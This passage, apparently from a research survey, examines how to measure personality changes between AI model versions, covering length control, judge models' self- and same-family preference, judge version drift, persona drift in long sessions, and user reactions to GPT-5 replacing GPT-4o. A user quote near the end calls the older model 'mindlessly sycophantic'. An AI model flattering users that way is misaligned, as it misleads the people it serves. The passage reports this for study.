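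Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that also controls for the number of emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and Markdown. Adjusting for sentiment and emojis makes sense when ranking models by substance, but in a measure of persona it would remove much of what the researcher wants to find.

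### When brevity is part of the character

Under the definition of persona used here, a model's habitual answer length is part of its persona. A user would notice the difference in manner between a version that usually answers in 16 words and one that usually answers in 52. People comparing the quality of two models, by contrast, usually treat length as a nuisance because they want to know which model gives better answers.

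Suppose a judge compares an old and a new version's answers to 1,000 prompts and picks the new version's answer as warmer in 700 pairs, or 70%. The new version also tends to write longer answers. In 200 of the 1,000 pairs, the two answers are within 10% of each other in length, and the judge picks the new version in 110 of those, or 55%.

The 70% measures how often a user who moves to the new version will get a reply that the judge considers warmer than before, including any warmth that comes from writing more. The 55% measures how often the new version seems warmer when it writes about as much as the old one. This figure would be more useful to a company whose app limits every reply to 50 words. As strengths, the two results are 0.40 and 0.10.

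Statisticians would call the first figure a total effect of the version change. Length is a mediator, a step through which the version change affects the verdict, and the second figure is an attempt to estimate the direct effect that remains when length can't differ. Dubois and colleagues describe their correction in these terms. The two figures measure different effects, so neither is the "unbiased" one.

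The drop from 70% to 55% doesn't prove that length biased the judge's warmth ratings, because expressing warmth takes words. The older driving-test reply is 36 words longer than the newer one, and its sympathetic opening and closing question account for 18 of them. Matching answers on length would exclude many pairs in which only one version included such kind remarks. Length and warmth are also hard to separate in the two Llama 4 Maverick versions, since the one that was more verbose in nearly every pair was also more empathetic in most of them.

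The matched pairs may also involve different kinds of prompt from the rest, which the researcher should check. If the two versions write equally long answers mainly to factual questions, where neither has much reason to be warm, the figure will be close to 50% even if one version is warmer on personal questions. With 200 matched pairs, the 95% interval around 55% runs from about 48% to 62%, so the versions might not differ at all at equal length.

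A regression can use all 1,000 pairs instead of 200. The researcher replaces "wins" with "is warmer" in AlpacaEval's formula and again sets the length term to zero. This works well if each version sometimes writes the longer answer. If the new version's answers are always at least twice as long, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. Asking both versions for 50-word answers would produce pairs of similar length, but the instruction might also change their tone.

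It is best to report both percentages and each version's typical answer length. A reader who sees "warmer in 70% of pairs, 55% at equal length, median answer up from 50 words to 120" can tell that the new version gives longer answers and that most of its measured gain in warmth is associated with the extra length. The padding test described above can show whether empty words alone make the judge rate an answer as warmer.

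Formatting needs the same treatment. The judge can compare the answers as written, then again after a program removes the headings, bullets and bold type from both. If the judge rates the new version as colder only when the formatting is present, the formatting is responsible. Users may still find the new version cold, because they see the formatted answers.

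## How does the choice of judge change the result?

A model used as a judge has its own tendencies, and one of the answers it compares may show the same ones. If the newer version of a model judges its own driving-test reply against the older version's and picks its own, the result could be due to the reply's qualities or to the judge's bias toward the tendencies they share.

A judge can favour its own answers (self-preference), answers by other models in its family (same-family preference), or answers by models that behave like it, whoever made them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence of these biases. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that judges recognise and favour their own outputs, and Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that judges favour models that function similarly to them. Replacing the newer version as judge with an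 older model from the same family therefore removes self-preference but not same-family preference. Even a competitor's model may resemble one version more than the other, and so favour it.

### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues had models from four openly available families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge answers to 194 prompts. Four families make six pairs, and each family judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No model judged an answer it had written.

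Leaving ties aside, an answer scores 1 if the judge picks it in both orders, 0 if the judge picks the other answer both times, and 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order. A judge's support for a family is that family's average score. The two scores in a pair always add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

A simple test for bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. The Qwen judge looks strongly biased on this test, since it gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

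But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, so even a fair Qwen judge would give Qwen more than average support. Across the four families, the obvious test's results correlated at 0.95 with answer strength as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model, so the test was mostly measuring quality.

Awuni and colleagues correct this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They compare the support a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three. The last column shows the result of the obvious test on the same figures.

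| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

Qwen and Yi turn out to have the same lift. To see why the obvious test separated them, write the support that judge j gives family c as

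support(j, c) = 0.5 + q(c) + e(j, c)

where q(c) is how far the whole panel rates the family above or below average, and e(j, c) is the extra support from this particular judge. The obvious test gives 4/3 × (q + e) for a judge's own family. The corrected one gives 4/3 × e, because q is the same whoever is judging. For Qwen, q is about 0.063 and e about 0.057. For Yi, e is also about 0.057, but q is −0.060, so the weakness of Yi's answers almost exactly hides the bias of its judge.

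On average over the four families, judges supported answers from related models 6.7 percentage points more than other judges supported the same answers (a lift of 0.067, 95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). For comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues consulted was 1.09 points, although AlpacaEval win rates don't measure quite the same thing.

The direction of the effect seems secure, since it was positive in all 72 combinations of analysis choices that Awuni and colleagues tried. Its size is less certain. The estimates ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, and leaving out the Qwen judge cut the main estimate to 0.037. All four model families are also fairly old.

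### Better answers or more familiar ones?

A judge might be right to favour answers from its own model family if they have merits that other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one of the three labellers under criteria fixed in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. If same-family answers were better, adding the human verdict to a regression should shrink the same-family effect. On the pairs they could match, the coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382.

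This evidence is useful but not conclusive. The panel of judges matched the human verdict only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label. Controlling for the human verdict can remove only the part of quality that the verdict measures, and these verdicts were noisy.

Familiarity explains more of the same-family effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable a judge found each answer by averaging the log probabilities that the judge assigned to the tokens in its first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. When the researchers added the difference in predictability between the two answers to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

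The regression doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change when a researcher adds a variable, even without any causal connection. Still, the result gives researchers something to check before they trust a judge, if they can obtain its token probabilities.

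Awuni and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between the judge's style and the candidate's, measured with an ordinary embedding, explained the bias, and found no relationship. Style could still explain it, because embeddings capture the form of a text poorly.

### What averaging both orders removes

In the same study, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

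One might put this down to close calls, but close calls can't produce a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge has a steady preference for one answer and picks it with probability p each time, independently of the order. The chance that its two verdicts differ is

2p(1 − p)

which is at most 0.5, when the judge is guessing. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. Its verdicts name different answers if it picks the first position twice or the second position twice, so the chance is

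q² + (1 − q)²

At q = 0.88 this is about 0.79, which matches the Gemma judge's rate. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, and reversals alone can't distinguish close calls from a mild preference for a position.

Averaging the two orders stops a position preference from helping either answer, because each answer gets one vote. It also hides any real preference on those pairs. For example, a judge might find the older driving-test reply slightly warmer but nearly always pick the reply it reads first. It would then vote once for each reply, and the pair would score 0.5. A researcher who used this judge could conclude that the two versions were equally warm when the judge had mostly chosen by position.

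Averaging also hides bias. Among pairs with the same verdict in both orders, the average same-family lift was 0.211, about three times the main figure. Awuni and colleagues rightly don't treat 0.211 as the true value, because these pairs are a selected group, and far more of them came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge. But a small measured bias can come from an impartial judge or from one whose verdicts depend mostly on the order, and the reversal rate helps to distinguish them.

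### Rubrics and hidden names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving judges explicit criteria and hiding which model wrote each answer prevents favouritism. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden, using five criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

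Like Awuni and colleagues, they hold the answer fixed, comparing the position it gets from the model that wrote it with its average position from the other seven models. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. The difference was positive for every judge, from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A judge's win rate for its own answers is not enough to measure self-preference, because other judges may rank those answers similarly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the full panel also ranked Opus first, and its self-preference was a fairly ordinary 0.97 positions. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, but still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

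Neither giving the judges criteria nor hiding the models' names made much difference to self-preference. The average was 1.26 positions without the criteria, on a sample of 100 questions. On a sample of 200 questions, it was 1.24 with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so judges evidently favour their own work even without seeing the names.

Their results also contain evidence of same-family preference. Judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it can't fully separate self-preference from same-family preference. But if judges had shown no preference for the other answer from their family, the average would have been only about 0.6, so they must on average have favoured that answer nearly as much as their own. A researcher therefore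 gains little by swapping one judge for another from the same family.

Ansari and colleagues published before a review by doctors was complete, so their figures show how the judges differ but not which of them is right.

### Disputes about the size of the bias

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when models selected ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. They asked ten models to choose the 20 most useful items for a story from a list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. Each model still had recognisable tastes, since a simple classifier could identify the selector 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

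Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. This left a self-preference of 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling which answer is better.

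This is consistent with the medical results, because the medical answers contained a lot of each model's own prose. Together with the finding about predictability, it makes it likely that much of the bias comes from wording and style. A test of medical or mathematical quality could remove some of the style before judging, but a persona test has to keep it, so the bias is harder to avoid.

In a further experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The difference was about 0.4 points and hardly depended on who had really made the selection. In the medical study, real model names slightly reduced self-preference, perhaps because a name is a less explicit sign that the answer is the judge's own. Researchers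 should hide both authorship labels and model names, including any line in an answer where the model introduces itself.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, question whether self-preference bias has a consistent direction across judges. They paired answers that two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. For each judge, they took the rate at which it picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Of 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest result, 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, −0.229.

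Those negative values are hard to interpret because the method checks how a judge treats other answers, but not how other judges treat this judge's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. If most other judges would also have passed over those answers, the low rate would be due to the answers and not the judge, much as Yi's weak answers hid its bias as a judge in the obvious test. The two scoring models may have rated Claude's answers higher than most judges would.

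Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. Asking about one named trait at a time may help in a similar way, though nobody has tested that here.

### When the judge is replaced

A new version of a judge can give different verdicts on the same texts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a November preprint, Guo (2026) asked language models to review submissions to a machine-learning conference on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 mean acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. In both comparisons, the newer version accepted no paper that the older one had rejected. Rerunning the same version on 24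 papers changed the outcome for at most five of them.

When Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, their acceptance rates on a smaller sample still differed by 79 percentage points.

The two judges agreed more on the order of the papers than on their ratings. Each model also estimated where a paper stood among all submissions. On 57 papers, the estimates from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, even though Opus 5.5 was much stricter, with an acceptance rate 44 percentage points lower. On a different set of papers, two runs of the same version had a correlation of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. The two versions therefore also ranked the papers somewhat differently.

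To find out where the strictness came from, Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text. Replacing the earlier version's critique with the later one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, averaged over the two raters. After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, the later version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version's. Another model checked these weaknesses against a sample of the papers and judged most of them well founded for both versions. So the newer judge was finding more faults, not only marking the same ones more harshly.

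A trait judge could change in a similar way. If a new judge detected more small signs of warmth, it would mark warmth as relevant in more pairs, and the trait strengths would shift even though the answers were the same.

Shorter reports on other tasks point the same way:

- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2 as a judge of research proposals changed 59% of the top selections. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could barely rank them.
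- *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares five pairs of judge versions on student essays. Strictness changed in all five, but not always in the same direction, so a researcher can't correct for an update by assuming that newer judges are stricter.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 put about 5 of 45 pairs of models in a different order.

Suppose a researcher has a judge rate the older version's warmth in February, and the average is 7.5 out of 10. In September, the researcher has an updated judge rate the newer version, and the average is 6. The newer version might be colder, or the updated judge might be stricter, and the researcher can't tell which from the two averages. Having one judge compare both versions' answers side by side removes the effect of a general change in strictness. But a series of these comparisons can still be inconsistent if each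 uses a different judge and the judges interpret warmth differently.

The researcher should keep the judge's exact version (not an alias), instructions and settings fixed for the whole series of comparisons. Open models make this easier because anyone can keep a copy. Storing every answer from the models being compared is just as important. If a provider retires the judge, the researcher can then rerun all the earlier comparisons with its replacement and see how much the change of judge affects the results.

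Another check is to have the judge repeatedly score the same set of answers that people have already labelled. If its verdicts on them change, the judge has changed, not the models under test. *Who Drifted* (2026) turns this into a formal method and simulates a change of judge by substituting a smaller model or telling the same model to be stricter.

A frozen judge can still give different verdicts from one run to the next. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 5.16% of verdicts changed on a rerun for one Sonnet version and 14.71% for the other. A researcher needs to know this rate before treating a small change in a trait as real.

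### Judging a version and its successor

In all the studies of favouritism described so far, judges decided which answer was better. When a judge compares warmth or formality instead, familiarity could affect the result in more than one way. The judge might credit familiar prose with every attractive trait, or it might treat its own style as normal and notice a trait only in answers that differ from that style. In the second case, a chatty judge would underrate the chattiness of related models.

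Awuni and colleagues compared different model families, but a version and its successor usually belong to the same family. Suppose the judge is also from that family, and that it adds a to the older version's chance of winning and b to the newer version's. The result is then wrong by roughly b − a, so the bias cancels if the judge favours both equally.

The judge may have been trained at about the same time as one of the versions, or on similar data, in which case b − a won't be zero. In the extreme case, a company always uses its latest model as the judge. Each new version would then judge itself against its predecessor, and any self-preference would favor the new version every time. If the bias were as large for a trait as it is for quality, an advantage of 0.067 in the share of wins would raise the trait's strength by about 0.13, because strength is the share of wins minus the share of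 losses.

Using a judge from another model family makes this less likely, but the newer version might still resemble that judge more than the older version does. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the researcher can check whether it assigns much higher probability to one version's answers than to the other's.

### Two judges on the same traits

The best direct evidence on traits comes from Findeis and colleagues, who compared ten models using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, then repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both judges labelled the same 4,971 pairs of answers for the same 40 traits. An OpenAI judge would have been a poor choice, because one answer in every pair came from GPT-4o.

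Two judges can disagree about a trait for reasons unrelated to family, so Findeis and colleagues use the GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, as a baseline. For politeness, the Gemini judge's strengths were higher than the Claude judge's by an average of 0.40 for the Gemini models, 0.30 for the GPT models and 0.12 for the Claude models. Subtracting the GPT baseline leaves 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 for the Gemini family and 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18 for the Claude family. These signs are what one would expect if each judge scored its own family as more polite.

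Averaged over all 40 traits, the figures were 0.025 for Gemini and −0.016 for Claude. The signs are consistent with same-family preference, but the averages are tiny. Individual traits moved much more. The mean absolute value was 0.111 for Gemini and 0.073 for Claude, and the largest was 0.54.

The small averages could hide a judge's bias toward its own model family, because some traits are desirable and others aren't. If a judge rated related models as friendlier and less evasive, the two differences would cancel out. But the individual results don't look much like this kind of bias either. The largest figure, 0.54, was for "provides conclusions without full reasoning", and the Gemini judge also rated Gemini models as relatively more avoidant (0.31) and less engaged with the user (−0.39). It seems more likely that the two judges interpreted the descriptions differently, in ways that happened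 to match the families' styles. Findeis and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart.

The choice of judge matters for tracking versions if the two judges measure different changes. This table uses their figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all relative to GPT-4o.

| Trait | Gemini judge | Change | Claude judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more polite | 0.47 to −0.18 | −0.65 | −0.22 to −0.42 | −0.20 |
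| Has a friendlier tone | 0.48 to −0.10 | −0.58 | 0.35 to 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.55 to −0.03 | −0.58 | 0.49 to 0.05 | −0.44 |
| More actively engages with the user | 0.25 to −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.55 to 0.23 | −0.32 |
| Is more verbose | 0.74 to 0.38 | −0.36 | 0.75 to 0.43 | −0.32 |

The judges' strengths for engagement are 0.30 apart for both versions, so the change between versions is almost the same with either judge. For politeness, the size of the change depends on the judge. The Gemini judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly more polite than GPT-4o, while the Claude judge rated it less polite. The drop in politeness from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the next version is three times as large with the Gemini judge as with the Claude judge. Both judges rated the newer version less polite, less friendly and less complimentary.

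Judges don't always agree even on the direction of a change. From GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat, the strength of "makes more confident statements" fell by 0.25 according to the Gemini judge and rose by 0.62 according to the Claude judge. Neither judge is related to these models, so model family doesn't explain the disagreement. The trait may be too vague, since the study's two human labellers barely agreed on when it applied (kappa 0.10).

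Most large differences remain when the judge changes. Where both judges found a significant result, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. For a typical trait, the two judges' rankings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.830, while resampling one judge's verdicts gave 0.927. Findeis and colleagues recommend using a judge from another family to confirm any single-trait difference between families, and the politeness result is a good reason to do the same for successive versions. The Claude judge credited Claude models with relatively more bold and italic text than the Gemini judge did (by 0.25), but this formatting can be counted directly.

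## Do the scores agree with one another and with people's sense of a changed character?

Two model judges that score the same traits on the same answers use mostly the same method, so they may make the same mistakes. The evidence that a persona has changed is stronger if a judge, a count of stylistic features and an embedding all show it, and stronger still if people who use the model agree.

### A judge and six counted features

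A model's manner can drift during a long conversation even though its version stays the same. To measure this, Ding, Yu and colleagues (*CONTEXTECHO*, 2026) collected 57 long sessions of people working with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their main experiment uses one session with 1,242 user messages. At 12 points in it, they gave a model about 30,000 characters of the conversation so far and then asked an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" For comparison, they asked the same question after an equal amount of meaningless filler text.

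Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, rated every reply from 0 to 3. A reply typical of an assistant, such as one that disclaims personal preferences, gets a 3, and a reply that simply picks Python gets a 0. The drift gap is the average rating after filler minus the average rating after the real conversation. On five questions about coding and the model itself, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30.

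Ding and colleagues also wanted a check that didn't depend on a judge. For each reply, they computed six features:

- the rate of hedging phrases, such as "as an AI"
- the rate of expressive phrases, such as "I love"
- whether the reply commits to a named thing, such as Python or chess
- the number of long dashes
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the logarithm of the length

They then applied principal component analysis to 600 replies. The first direction accounted for 35% of the variation, and the judge had more often rated replies further along it as drifted.

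The agreement between the judge and the fingerprint is partly built in. The judge's instructions call for high ratings for hedged replies and low ratings for unhedged preferences, and three of the fingerprint's six features count the same things. The agreement is therefore evidence that the judge was responding to something in the text, but it doesn't show that a different definition of persona would lead to the same result.

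Comparing with a different task is more revealing. Ding and colleagues asked models for a single command with no introduction, and recorded whether the models complied and how long their replies were. The table shows results for three Claude models. The compliance figures combine three sessions, and the other two columns come from the main session.

| Model | Judge's drift gap | Fall in compliance | Length after real conversation, relative to filler |
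|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 53 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 38 points | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | About 0 | 18 points | 7.9 times |

The judge's ratings and the compliance figures put the models in the same order, while length puts them in the reverse order, as it did in two other sessions. Opus 4.1 appears hardly affected by a long conversation when measured only by the judge's ratings, but appears to be the most affected model when measured only by length.

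### Agreement between judges

Ding and colleagues tested the judge by having GPT-5 rate 190 of the same replies. The two judges gave the same rating 61.1% of the time and were within one point 93.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.42 and the Spearman correlation was 0.75.

These two figures differ because the judges ranked the replies similarly but used the scale differently. Kappa counts a 2 and a 3 as full disagreement, and it corrects for matches expected by chance, which would be about a third with these ratings. A Spearman correlation depends only on order, so it stays high if one judge is consistently stricter.

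If one judge is simply stricter than another, the difference cancels out when a researcher subtracts one average from another, but judges can also differ in how they score particular kinds of reply. Ding and colleagues used five judges in a larger experiment with all 57 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 as the tested model. The average drift gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across the judges, so whether the model appeared to have drifted at all depended on the judge. Yet all five judges' scores showed larger gaps for Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap, particularly a small one.

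Judges can also agree on a wrong result when the sample of replies is bad. In a small check with five replies per condition, both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00, meaning it seemed more like an ordinary assistant after the real conversation. The provider had been returning some empty replies. When Ding and colleagues repeated the check with 125 replies per condition through another provider, the gaps were 0.44 and 0.54.

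### Word choice and meaning

Embeddings and word counts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same texts. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared how much people's and models' writing changes over the years. They collected 6,086 documents by 412 researchers, Reddit users and journalists, each of whom had written for at least five years in a row. For every document, three models wrote a counterpart with the same topic keywords and target length.

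The researchers represented each document in three ways: as weighted word counts reduced to ten numbers, as a sentence embedding of 384 numbers, and as 20 features for personality, sentiment and readability. For each author they averaged the documents from each year, took the straight-line distance between one year's average and the next, and added up the distances. The table shows the share of people whose total was larger than their matched model's.

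| Representation | DeepSeek | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| Sentence embeddings | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Personality, sentiment and readability | 76% | 83% | 97% |

The models usually changed more than the people when measured by word counts, but less when measured by sentence embeddings. Both results held for all three models, and held again when the models received summaries of their writing from earlier years.

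Some of this movement is ordinary variation between documents. The models were frozen, so their writing could differ from year to year only because of the topics, the requested lengths and random sampling. The collection has 500 abstracts by 100 researchers over five years, so each researcher's yearly average rests on one abstract, and the "drift" between two years is the distance between two abstracts. A person who writes about varied things would score highly for drift even if their style never changed. But Cao and colleagues applied all three representations to the same documents, so the opposite rankings still show that the choice of representation matters.

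### Different quantities or noisy ones?

Two scores may disagree because they measure different things. Suppose one update to a model turns its driving-test advice into bullets but keeps the sympathy, while another drops the sympathy but keeps the paragraph. A count of lists would show a large change for the first update, and a judge of warmth would show one for the second. Both scores would be right, but averaging them would make the two updates look alike.

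Scores can also disagree because they are noisy. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs many pairs of versions and can divide the prompts into two halves. The correlation between a score on one half and the same score on the other half is its reliability. If r(X, Y) is the correlation between score X on one half and score Y on the other, an estimate of their correlation without noise is

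r(X, Y) ÷ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose an embedding distance and a style distance correlate at 0.4. If both have a reliability of 0.9, the correlation corrected for measurement noise is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, so they mostly measure different things. If both have a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, so noise hid most of their agreement.

A high correlation between two scores also needs checking, because a shared influence can produce it. If every new version in the sample writes longer answers, two scores that both respond to length will rise together whether or not the tone changes.

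### What users said about GPT-5

Scores could all agree about a change that no user would notice. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with little warning, and this is the best-documented case of users noticing a change. Much of the research on it concerns people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner.

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots, which then had over 27,000 members. They took the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, grouped them by embedding, had Claude Sonnet 4 name the groups, and checked the names by hand. Coping with model updates and loss accounted for 16.7% of the posts, or about 252. Of these, about 68 described a rupture or grief, and about 52 compared versions. One user wrote that GPT-5 "feels kinda heartless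 in comparison" with GPT-4o. About 23 more were about changes to ChatGPT's spoken voice, which no measure of text covers.

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) returned to the same forum later in 2025, when it had over 75,000 members. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments, surveyed people in several companion communities (keeping 43 of 502 responses after removing spam and weak entries), and interviewed 13 people. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up 33.4% of the forum discussions. Some interviewees said that GPT-4o had a sense of humour and a spontaneity that GPT-5 lacked.

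Some people liked the change. One survey respondent called GPT-5 "not overblown which is far better", and another said their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". These people and the ones who missed GPT-4o seem to be describing much the same shift to a more reserved manner, but they disagree about whether they like it. A study that recorded only satisfaction would show the two groups' opposite reactions but miss that both had perceived the same change of character.

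The timing of the reaction is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues measured how pleasant the words in the forum were each day. Pleasantness rose slowly before the release and fell slowly afterwards, with only a small jump at the release. The gradual fall could come from a change of persona that people discovered over weeks, but it could equally come from the safety restrictions that users complained about after the release, or from the forum's rapid growth.

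### A larger sample with a doubtful measurement

Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, looked beyond companion users by collecting 22,411 comments from four general AI forums, 937 from before the release of GPT-5 and 21,474 from after it. Average sentiment fell from 0.479 to 0.435 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fall is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but small, and different people may have commented before and after. Keyword lists flagged 48.65% of the comments as describing AI in human terms, but a comment can do that without claiming that a model's character has changed. Phrases such as "Not what I expected" appeared in only 2.23% of the comments.

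Shang and Liu also tried to compare users' impressions with the models' replies by sending 81 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. GPT-5's replies had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, and scored exactly zero for both warmth and formality. Shang and Liu take this as objective support for the users' complaints, but a failed measurement is much more likely, since a model that users found usable can't have given almost empty replies to requests for empathy or creative writing. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5 as a judge, because its hidden reasoning sometimes used up the token allowance before the visible answer was complete.

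According to the paper's notice, AI models were its primary research agents. The notice also mentions reviewers' complaint that the probe results were implausible, which it attributes to errors by AI reviewers. The forum data may still be sound, but the comparison with the models' replies shouldn't count as evidence that a warmth score matches people's impressions.

### A judge that found GPT-5 friendlier

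The trait scores from Findeis and colleagues offer a better comparison. Contrary to the complaints, their judge rated GPT-5-Chat friendlier than GPT-4o.

Several things could explain why a user found GPT-5 heartless despite this result. Findeis and colleagues used single prompts from Chatbot Arena, while the companion users had months of shared history, custom instructions and intimate subjects. A version could be friendlier to strangers asking for recipes and more distant with someone who calls it a husband. GPT-5-Chat also ended more answers with a follow-up question. A judge may count that as friendly, but it doesn't replace the humour that users missed. The version behind ChatGPT may also have differed from the one Findeis and colleagues tested, at least in its system prompt.

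The users' expectations may also have influenced what they perceived. They knew that OpenAI had replaced the model, many of them were upset about losing GPT-4o, and they were reading one another's complaints. One user reported that GPT-5 had described itself as "not the same being" as their companion. People in this position could perceive a change of character in replies that a stranger would find unchanged. The forum posts can't show how much of the perceived change came from the replies and how much from knowing about the update.

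### Changes to the product

Users also experience a model through a product, and companies often change several parts of the product at once. Survey respondents told Lee and colleagues that new restrictions had changed how their companions talked. A company can add restrictions like these without replacing the model. To users, a refusal caused by a separate safety filter looks the same as one caused by a new version's training.

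*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of another chatbot, Character AI, to the app version in use at the time. Average ratings rose and fell between versions. The 53,927 reviews with one or two stars often included phrases such as "bring back old c.ai", which sounds like a complaint about character. But the main themes in these reviews also included content filters, login failures, advertising, missing features and slow servers. In addition, app versions don't necessarily match model versions, since a company can update either without the other.

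Evidence about later changes has the same limits. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, restrictions and removed features. Across the events, expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief in Reddit posts rose immediately. Reactions were often stronger when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

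These results are a good reason to take such changes seriously, but they can't show how often a new version upsets people. Do and colleagues included an event only if users had completely lost access to the companion or there was already evidence of a negative reaction, which excluded updates that nobody minded. Grief also isn't a measure of persona distance, because a person can grieve for a companion that has disappeared without comparing it with anything.

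### Drift within one version

Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI said that their companion's personality kept shifting even when the version stayed the same. One felt that the companion's answers were different after every break. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that 22.22% of the posts about model changes described such shifts, but this figure is doubtful. They give the same percentage for posts about preserving a companion, and the five groups of posts they describe already add up to 100% without one for drift.

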